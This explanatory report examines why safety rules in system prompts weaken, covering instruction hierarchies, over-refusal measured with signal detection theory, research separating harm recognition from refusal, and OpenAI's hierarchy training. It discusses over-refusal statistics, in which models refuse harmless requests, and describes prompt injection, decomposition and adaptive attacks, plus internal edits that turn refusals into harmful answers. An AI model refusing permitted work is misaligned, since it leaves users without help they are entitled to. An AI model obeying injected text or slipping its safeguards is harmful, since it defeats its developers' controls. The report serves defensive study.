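# Safety instructions in system prompts: why they weaken on unfamiliar inputs and against split-up attacks

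## What a safety prompt is and what it depends on

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It usually sets the model's role, its tone, the format of its answers and the things it should avoid, and users normally never see it. Microsoft's guide for designers, *System prompt engineering*, lists system message, system instruction and meta-prompt as other names for it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a convention that these instructions apply throughout the conversation and override anything in later messages that conflicts with them.

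The safety prompt is the part of the system prompt that tells the model what to refuse or avoid. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* gives developers a sample to adapt, with a dozen headings from hate speech to firearms. Most headings have a single sentence of instruction, and the sample ends with the exact words the model should use when it declines. Some of its rules are easy to check, such as the ban on profanity, but it also forbids "unreasonable" replies, which are a matter of opinion. Mu and colleagues study only instructions that a tester can mark pass or fail, which includes "respond only in English" but excludes a general request to be humorous. They call such an instruction a guardrail, but other researchers use that word for software outside the model, so this report uses "prompt rule" instead. The system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from two public libraries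 of custom assistants contained 5.1 prompt rules on average.

### How the text reaches the model

Developers enter the system prompt in a separate field, which Real Python's *system prompt* lists as "instructions" in one of OpenAI's interfaces, "system" in Anthropic's and "system_instruction" in Google's. Most of that separation is gone by the time the text reaches the model. A small piece of code, the chat template, joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with markers to show where each message starts and whose it is. The model then continues the sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that chat models do nothing more than this, and that a template with the wrong markers makes their performance drastically worse. Hugging Face's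 *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the model does not retain the conversation between turns, so it processes the whole text again each time.

A rule about email therefore sits in the same stream of text as the user's request and any message the assistant opens. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For years, websites had a fault called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed this by marking input as data, which the database engine cannot execute. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data are both just text from which to predict the next token. The system prompt takes precedence only because model makers train models to respect the markers that set it apart.

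### Two other places to put a safeguard

Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers with which it computes its output, so that it refuses or avoids harm without any instruction in the prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the general procedure for shaping a model's behaviour. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward signals include safety, the resulting habits apply in every conversation, including those with no system prompt. However, developers can't remove these habits by deleting a sentence, as they can with an instruction in a prompt.

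An external check is software outside the model that inspects or blocks its inputs, outputs or actions. For example, Ahmed and Iyer (2025) explain in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* that Google's content filters check a Gemini model's output and block it if it meets certain criteria. Some filters are fixed, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, while others let the developer set a threshold in four categories of harm. If a company wanted no email sent to outsiders, the external check would be a mail server that rejects outside addresses.

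### Why developers use safety prompts

The most obvious reason to put safety instructions in a system prompt is convenience. A developer who rents a model over the internet may be unable to retrain it, but can add an instruction to the prompt in a minute, and a colleague in the legal department can read the instruction.

A system prompt can also be changed faster than a model can be replaced. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The problem was flattery rather than dangerous requests, but the same difference in speed would apply to a safety prompt.

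Instructions can also be more exact than a filter. Ahmed and Iyer, product managers at Google Cloud, point out that a developer can define nudity as a particular culture understands it and list exceptions. If "avoid dangerous content" makes the model overly cautious, the developer can narrow the instruction to violence or illegal drugs.

Google reports from its own testing that in many situations well-written instructions are "often more effective than safety filters at generating safe outputs", but it publishes no figures with that claim. The same guidance describes filters as the barrier against "motivated attack", so the claim is best read as being about ordinary customers. Ahmed and Iyer acknowledge that instructions are in theory more susceptible to jailbreaks (inputs written to get round a model's restrictions) and can make a model overcautious on borderline topics, and that complicated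 ones can lower the quality of answers generally. They recommend using both instructions and filters.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested six models as agents, which act through software tools instead of only writing replies. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, but did almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro (up 0.3) or Claude Opus 4.5 (up 0.4), and GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly worse with them. A guardrail that intervened while the agent was working added between 2.8 and 7.7 points and beat the instructions on every model. This does not refute Google's statement, which concerns a different kind of check on a different kind of output. The paper's explanation is that strong models have already absorbed most of what the instructions contain. If so, the result is evidence mainly against general advice to behave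 safely. General safety training cannot teach a model that one particular firm forbids outside email, so the prompt is the natural place for rules like that.

### Two meanings of "outside the training distribution"

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which someone trained or tested a safeguard and those it meets in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the basic case as

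P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y),

where x is the input and y the correct answer to it. The inputs may stay exactly as they were while the answers change. "Send this to Priya" is the same request on Monday as it was on Friday, but if Priya left the company over the weekend, the right response is now to decline. The paper adds that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure; what matters is which features changed and whether safe behaviour depends on them.

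*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B, an external check that sorts harmful prompts from harmless ones. It classified 91% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 34% of prompts newly written for the study. Replacing the template around the prompts with six others changed its accuracy by only one percentage point, so a test that varied only the templates would have made it seem very robust.

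With a safety prompt, "outside the training distribution" can mean two different things.

An "unfamiliar" input can mean one unlike those on which the model learned to obey system prompts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's public document on how its models should behave, acknowledges that no training process covers every situation. It also says that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

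An input can also be unfamiliar if it is unlike those the prompt's author had in mind. OpenAI touches on this too when it compares its document to a written constitution, which cannot foresee every case that will come up under it. Such an input may closely resemble the model's training data even though the rule doesn't cover it.

Suppose an office assistant that drafts and sends messages is given the rule "Do not send email to anyone outside the company". A year later, the firm connects the assistant to its calendar, which emails an invitation to every guest. The model saw many calendar requests in training, but the rule's author never considered them. Rewriting the rule solves this problem. The firm then opens an office abroad, where staff ask for ordinary emails to outsiders in a language that seldom appeared alongside system prompts in the model's training. The author had exactly such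 emails in mind, but the model may not apply the rule reliably in that language. Better wording may do little to help, and the firm could need a better-trained model.

### Four conditions for a prompt rule to work

The email rule can stop a message only if the rule is still in the context (the text the model receives at that moment). The model must also rank the rule above competing text, recognize that the request falls under it, and follow it.

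A model can't follow the email rule if the rule is missing from its context, even if it would otherwise obey. The software normally sends the system prompt again at every turn, but context is limited, and in long sessions the software may replace older text with a summary, which can omit a rule. Instructions added partway through a session, which Anthropic's interface, for one, allows, seem more likely to be lost this way than those at the top.

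The ranking of instructions matters when somebody wants the email sent. The user may insist that the accountant needs the file today. Or an incoming message may tell the assistant to forward the whole thread. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Model makers try to settle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, a trained ranking of system, user and tool text. OpenAI's version, the "chain of command", puts its own hard rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) notes that safety text in a prompt is not formally guaranteed to override what a user writes, and that hierarchy training helps substantially. The ranking also depends on the model knowing whose text it is reading. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that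 models tend to judge this by how the text sounds, even when the markers showing its source contradict it.

The rule also depends on the model recognizing that a recipient is an outsider. A user might ask the assistant to send the minutes to "project-team", a mailing list that includes two contractors, or to an address at a firm whose name differs from the company's by one letter. A model that always tries to follow the rule will still break it in these cases, because nothing it can see shows that the recipients include an outsider. OpenAI makes the general point that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction.

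The model must also act on what it has recognised. Mu and colleagues report that models often fail to follow their system prompts even when nothing conflicts with them. In one test, they added between one and twenty if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring certain words under a certain condition. They sent prepared messages that triggered the rules and checked the replies with simple code. The test involved no attacker and no long conversation history. All the models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their scores fell towards zero as the number grew. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so the scores are out of date. The test is still useful because the rules were in the context and nothing competed with them, so the models must have failed either to recognise that a rule applied or to act on it. The replies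 alone do not show which.

The rule works only if all four conditions hold, so small weaknesses add up. If, for illustration, each condition holds in 97% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, the rule works in about 89% of cases (0.97⁴). That would be a poor success rate for a company using the rule to keep information from its competitors.

A mail server that checks each address against a list of the company's domains depends on none of this. That is why David C advises developers to focus on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model concludes. But the server will miss calendar invitations if they leave by another route, since whoever set it up can overlook them as easily as the prompt's writer did. A list of domains also can't enforce an instruction to treat politics with caution.

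### How testers measure failure

The usual measure of a safeguard under attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result. If testers try 100 times to get the assistant to email an outsider and 12 messages go out, the rate is 12%. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Mu and colleagues use, gives agents an ordinary task in a setting such as a banking app and plants text meant to divert them to a different task. It counts the planted tasks that the agent completes, whether or not the agent also completes the user's task. It reports results on the user's tasks separately.

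An assistant that sends no email at all has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be read alongside a measure of how well the assistant performs legitimate tasks. Refusing a request that is safe to answer is called over-refusal, and safety prompts can easily cause it. Google's sample prompt for an online shop strictly prohibits any discussion of "public safety". If the assistant followed this literally, it would only apologize to a customer who asked whether a recalled kettle might catch fire. Ahmed and Iyer advise developers to test on both a harmful set and a benign set, and to keep the two separate.

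An attack success rate also depends on the attacker. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence, so a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks may be a poor guide to how well the defence resists a patient attacker. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The email rule is not very vulnerable to this because it forbids a single visible act, so sending a document in ten outside emails breaks the rule ten times. A rule against helping anyone to write malware is more vulnerable because it forbids contributing to an outcome, and an attacker may be able to reach that outcome without sending any one request that plainly breaks the rule.

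## What a safety prompt changes inside the model

If a developer adds "refuse requests to write malware" to a system prompt, the model will usually refuse more of these requests. The instruction might help the model recognise harmful requests that it would otherwise have mistaken for ordinary programming questions. Or the model may already recognise malware requests as harmful, and the instruction only makes it more likely to refuse them.

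Better recognition of harmful requests would help the model answer fewer of them and refuse fewer harmless ones. If the prompt only makes the model more willing to refuse, it will also lead it to refuse some students who ask how antivirus software works. The developer still has to rely on the model's existing judgement, which is a poor basis for handling inputs nobody prepared it for.

### The first test, on eight small models

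Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, ran the first test of these two hypotheses. They needed harmful and harmless questions that were otherwise similar, because a difference in length or phrasing could be mistaken for recognition of harm. So they had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recycling. After filtering, they had 100 of each kind, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters answered every question 20 times, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. These were the official prompts for Llama 2 and Mistral and a shortened version of the Llama 2 prompt.

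A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state from which the model chooses the first word of its reply and plotted it in two dimensions for harmful and harmless questions. Adding safety prompts shifted both groups in similar directions, partly towards the region where the model refuses. The groups did not move noticeably further apart, though they should have if the prompts helped the model recognise harmful questions. A straight line already separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones without a safety prompt.

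The models' replies fit this picture. The table shows the percentages for the Llama 2 safety prompt.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, without → with prompt | Harmless questions refused, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0 → 0 | 4 → 21 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 4 → 1 | 6 → 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 → 5 | 1 → 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 → 20 | 0 → 5 |
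| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 → 12 | 0 → 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 → 3 | 0 → 1 |

Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, already refused every harmful question without the prompt. Adding it only made the model refuse five times as many harmless ones. With the prompt, the models with little safety training refused many more harmful questions and modestly more harmless ones. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Mistral Instruct 0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful questions with the shortened prompt.

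These models are now outdated, and the questions were easy. The two groups were already almost separate on the map, so a prompt had little room to separate them further. The map therefore doesn't rule out that prompts help with borderline requests.

Zheng and colleagues then used the finding to build a better prompt. Their method, DRO (directed representation optimization), starts from an ordinary safety prompt and converts its words into the lists of numbers by which the model represents them. It then adjusts those numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. For each question it computes

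Δ = f(x_θ) − f(x₀),

where x₀ is the hidden state under the original prompt, x_θ the hidden state under the adjusted one, and f a score that rises with the probability of refusal. The main part of the training objective is

L = −l log σ(Δ) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising L pushes harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, which an ordinary safety prompt does not do.

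Averaged over the eight models, DRO cut compliance with harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4% on AdvBench, a public collection. False refusals fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, but the harmless test questions were produced the same way as the training ones, so this result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions. DRO trains the prompt with one term for refusal and another that keeps harmful and harmless questions distinguishable. When the researchers removed only the refusal term, compliance was 10.0%, almost where it had started. Removing only the recognition term did not make the results worse. This is better evidence for the second hypothesis than the map is, because it comes from an intervention rather than from observation alone.

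However, a developer can't write a DRO prompt by hand. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the words nearest to the optimised numbers, they mostly got the original prompt back. DRO also needs access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model does not have.

### Telling better judgement from more refusals

Correct refusals and false refusals both rose in the table, and it is hard to tell by eye whether the models' judgement improved. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study people deciding whether a faint signal is present, separates the two possibilities. Here the signal is harm. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, in other words its rate of over-refusal. Then

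d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a proportion p of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmless requests form one bell curve along this scale, and harmful ones form another centered at a higher value. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The model refuses everything above some threshold, and the refusal criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Lowering c makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

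Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. For a model with d′ = 2.4 and c = 0.55, z(H) is 0.65 and z(FA) is −1.75, so the model refuses about 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. If a new system prompt lowers c to 0.30, z(H) rises to 0.90 and z(FA) to −1.50, which raises the refusal rates to about 82% and 7%. The value of this change depends on who is sending the requests. If 10 in 1,000 are harmful, the model stops less than one more harmful request on average and turns away about 26 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about nerve agents, but it clearly isn't for a cooking assistant.

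The same change in c causes more over-refusals when the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. At d′ = 1, it raises correct refusals from about 48% to 58% and over-refusals from 15% to 21%. At d′ = 0, the two rates are always equal, which matters for split-up tasks.

These formulas give rough estimates for only two models in the 2024 table, Vicuna and CodeLlama, because the other six have rates of 0% or 100%, at which z is infinite. Vicuna's d′ was about 3.1 both with and without the safety prompt, while its c fell from 0.76 to −0.12. CodeLlama's d′ went from 3.3 to 3.2 and its c from −0.10 to −0.74. The prompt therefore made these two models more inclined to refuse, but no better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. Whether the same is true of the other six is unclear, since zero false refusals among 100 questions is compatible with a wide range of true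 rates.

### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

A much larger test came in November 2026 from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask when the intent is unclear
- rely on sufficient evidence
- follow the highest-ranking instruction
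- treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted
- give safe partial help
- analyse or transform a text without obeying it

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones specified when it applied, and the third level added instructions for doubtful cases.

The researchers gave ten open-weight models the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, changing only the system prompt. The requests came from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest, the second of which contains safe requests that sound dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received much smaller samples. To avoid infinite values of z, the researchers added 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same correction when it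 applies d′ and c to models' predictions of their own refusals.

They then used partial η² to measure how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor explains. It is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Partial η² for discriminability (d′) | Partial η² for refusal criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
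| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Prompt clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

Refusal prompts gave the lowest average criterion (0.302) and answering prompts the highest (0.553), a difference roughly equal to the change in the worked example. All 13 models moved in that direction. Discriminability also varied with the prompt family, but most of the differences were not significant and their direction varied between models.

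Oddly, prompts that told the model to be helpful produced the best discrimination. Their average d′ was 2.46, compared with 2.28 for prompts about asking for clarification and 2.25 for prompts about evidence. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because any response to a dangerous request short of a refusal counts as a miss, even a cautious question. With c held constant, the 0.21 gap between the helpfulness and evidence prompts would mean about three percentage points more correct refusals and one point fewer over-refusals. The differences between models were much larger. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 across the ten models that received the full set of requests, so a developer who needs better judgement should probably change the model before rewriting the prompt.

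Clearer prompts led to more refusals. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those that also covered doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). However, the vague answering prompts only ask the model to be helpful, while their most detailed versions also tell it to refuse or hold back when a request is harmful. Some of the effect could therefore come from mentioning refusal more often rather than from clarity.

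The prompts also had only a partial effect on the model's behavior. Across all the requests, including a third set about conflicting instructions, refusals made up 20.8% of responses under refusal prompts and 15.5% under the others. Prompts about clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. So besides moving a threshold, a prompt can influence what the model does instead of complying.

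The judge is the weakest part of the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, classified the responses without seeing the requests. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. They matched on 18 of the 21 responses the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help. Misclassified refusals could distort d′ and c, particularly if some prompt families produce more ambiguous replies than others.

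The frontier models were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared, eight were unsafe, so each unsafe request accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the hit rate. The main result still holds without the frontier models, with prompt family having a partial η² of .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability. It also holds on the 28 shared requests (.215 and .060). The prompts were short and each pursued a single priority, and Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether long commercial system prompts or agents behave the same way.

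### Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured behaviour, so a model with a low d′ in their data may have detected harm and answered anyway. Research on hidden states suggests that this happens often.

The usual method is a subtraction. Researchers average the hidden states for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

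The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC* that Arditi and colleagues obtained a "refusal direction" this way. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Although the calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones, the direction does not necessarily represent harmfulness.

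In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes a few tokens later, after the chat template's closing markers. When harmful requests got past the model's refusals, their hidden states at the end of the request resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, they resembled those of harmless requests that the model was about to answer. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

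Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden state changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer to the question, and a model that was really refusing would not have given one. This objection doesn't affect the harmfulness result, but the researchers conceded that what they call refusal may be a shallow tendency to produce refusing words.

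Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are close together around the twelfth layer and diverge in the late layers. The same general structure appeared in five model families. They then trained models so that harmful requests activate both directions together, which cut the average attack success rate on two models by more than three quarters without increasing over-refusal. Those models seem to have been vulnerable largely because detecting harm was not reliably connected to refusing.

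The connection between recognizing harm and refusing can fail at a late stage. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a multilingual model, and found that the change that accompanies refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer. Strengthening the harmfulness signal once had no effect by the time it reached the output. Strengthening it at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a case in which a simple classifier reading layer 16 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 94.6% of the time, yet changing the processing at a single later layer could turn a safe refusal into a harmful answer. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports a similar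 order in models that run the same layers repeatedly, with harmfulness almost fully readable after one pass and the refusal direction taking longer to settle.

Models also seem to refuse in a similar way for different reasons. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared questions that models decline because they are sensitive with questions they decline because they can't know the answer. They paired each question with a closely matched one that the models would answer. The hidden state shifted in a similar direction between the answered and refused questions for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement. If a safety prompt acts on this shared mechanism, that may be one reason it so easily leads models to refuse harmless requests too.

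### Text that improves discrimination

Gupta and Tanwisuth's result is an average over hand-written prompts, and DRO shows that a prompt can reduce both kinds of error. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an example in ordinary words, using a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. When the reply began with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including a question about how to stop a Python program. An opening built around the word "Okay", which the researchers had found while looking for ways to trigger step-by-step reasoning, made its refusals more selective and its behaviour closer to that of versions trained as assistants. So a few words can change how well a model tells safe requests from unsafe ones, presumably by getting it to use knowledge it already has. But these words were at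 the start of a reply, not in a system prompt, and an assistant that already reasons by default may have less to gain.

Detailed instructions can improve replies in ways that d′ does not capture. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be harmful. It compared two additions to the prompt: a label describing the content of the message, and a protocol, developed with clinicians, on how to acknowledge the person, ask about immediate safety and direct them to support.

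The label, which told the model what kind of message it was reading, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on one set of messages from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one flagged problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol, which told the model what to do, reduced flagged problems in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. It also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most.

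In Phi-4-mini, Goel and colleagues found that the protocol moved hidden states away from refusal by roughly two to four standard deviations. On a set of messages chosen to include many refusals, they reversed that movement while leaving the protocol in place. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had flagged problems, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than the change in willingness to refuse, so the claim that safety prompts only move the refusal threshold is too strong. The experiment can't show whether the protocol made the model better at telling disclosures from harmful requests, because every message was a disclosure.

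Changing the weights can improve discrimination more directly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, asking models whether using a particular tool made sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Training four models on correct answers improved discrimination and raised accuracy on unseen questions by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks about when to act. Training the same models to imitate copies of themselves whose hidden states had been pushed towards saying yes moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination.

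## How models learn to obey system prompts, and where that learning runs out

A model gives its system prompt priority only because it learned to do so from examples. Mu and colleagues point out that this learned behavior can fail by accident as well as under attack.

How reliably a model follows its system prompt depends on what the developer trained for. The published chat template for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation with no marker to identify it. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, to follow system prompts, and it then did better than R1 on every one of their benchmarks. They took this to mean that DeepSeek had not made the skill a priority. A general ability to follow instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its system prompt. When the researchers moved the formatting rules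 in a standard test from the user's message to the system prompt, models that followed them well in one place did not always do so in the other.

### Disagreements about formatting

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often six 2024-generation models followed the system prompt when the user's instruction conflicted with it. They used 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible instructions. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the two instructions swapped, which made 1,200 test cases, and checked the replies with simple code.

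When given only one of the instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, the models obeyed only the system prompt in an average of 10% (Qwen 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. Adding a sentence that the model must always follow the system prompt's instruction raised GPT-4o's rate from 47% to 64% on the simpler prompts, the best result in the study.

Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in a single user message and attributed them to sources with different levels of authority. The table shows how often replies followed the instruction from the higher-ranking source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one of the two.

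| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over a blog | Expert majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Only one of the three social hierarchies, the expert majority, clearly swayed all three models. Each instruction held the higher rank equally often, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern more often than with the CEO. The researchers conclude that models absorb social hierarchies from ordinary text and that these influence them more than the system and user roles do, which is too strong for the other two hierarchies. The first column is more worrying for developers. Qwen and Claude usually followed the user over the system prompt, perhaps because the user's instruction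 came last and stood next to the task.

Geng and colleagues did not test safety rules. Safety training teaches a model to refuse to give a bomb recipe whatever its system prompt contains, but it does not teach the model to write ten sentences. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a safety prompt works, and are more relevant to rules that only the system prompt supplies, like the office assistant's ban on outside email.

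The two GPT models did show signs of having learned to rank instructions. When they mentioned that the instructions conflicted, they followed only the user's in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 38% for Llama 70B. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training.

### What the training examples contain

OpenAI described its first version of this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It used one kind of example for instructions that fit together and another for instructions that conflict.

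For instructions that didn't conflict, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicts, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't do anything else useful. So if the system prompt asks for a Spanish translation and the user's text contains a command, the model should translate the command. They treated any instruction on a web page as a conflict, which is a crude rule but easy to learn.

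Wallace and colleagues deliberately excluded jailbreaks, password extraction, and prompt injections through tools other than a browser from their training data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining data still improved its resistance to all three, by up to 34%. Training also worked far better than describing the hierarchy in a system prompt. However, the trained model became more likely to refuse innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless messages that looked like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but later work uses the same basic method of training on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions.

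Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a more recent OpenAI project, define the desired behaviour formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any responses, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For the office assistant, the system prompt first rules out every response that emails an outsider. The user's request for a summary in French narrows the set further. If an incoming message then asks the assistant to forward the thread to a stranger, no response can satisfy all three instructions, so the assistant drops the last one and keeps the other two. The formula works only if somebody has already worked out which responses each instruction allows. It can't settle whether emailing a mailing list with two contractors on it counts as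 emailing an outsider.

Each training exercise in IH-Challenge has a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message and a short program that grades the reply. The instruction might be to keep a PIN secret or to answer only in a certain data format. A second model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It tests messages on the current version of the model being trained and revises them based on which ones get it to break the instruction. The model being trained then writes several replies to the final message, and the training software reinforces those that pass.

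OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains why the exercises are so simple. The model may fail a hard task for lack of skill, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. *IH-Challenge* uses code to grade the answers because AI judges make mistakes, which the model can learn to exploit. The model could also score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, one of the four families of exercises consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a dummy PIN to test a form, and a refusal counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left this family out, the average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95% to 83%, and helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

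The full set raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. The success rate of attacks by paid testers, who could keep revising them, fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The training made the model modestly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

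The gains were also uneven. When the user contradicted OpenAI's system message or the developer's, the score rose from 83% or 84% to 95%. When the developer contradicted OpenAI, it stayed at 86%. An average score for "instruction hierarchy" can therefore hide a pair of roles for which the training didn't improve the score.

### Training on realistic prompts

Real system prompts are messier than an instruction to guard a PIN. Mu and colleagues' RealGuardrails benchmark uses 14 of the prompts they collected, edited for clarity, to test whether a model follows its rules when a user tries to steer it away from them.

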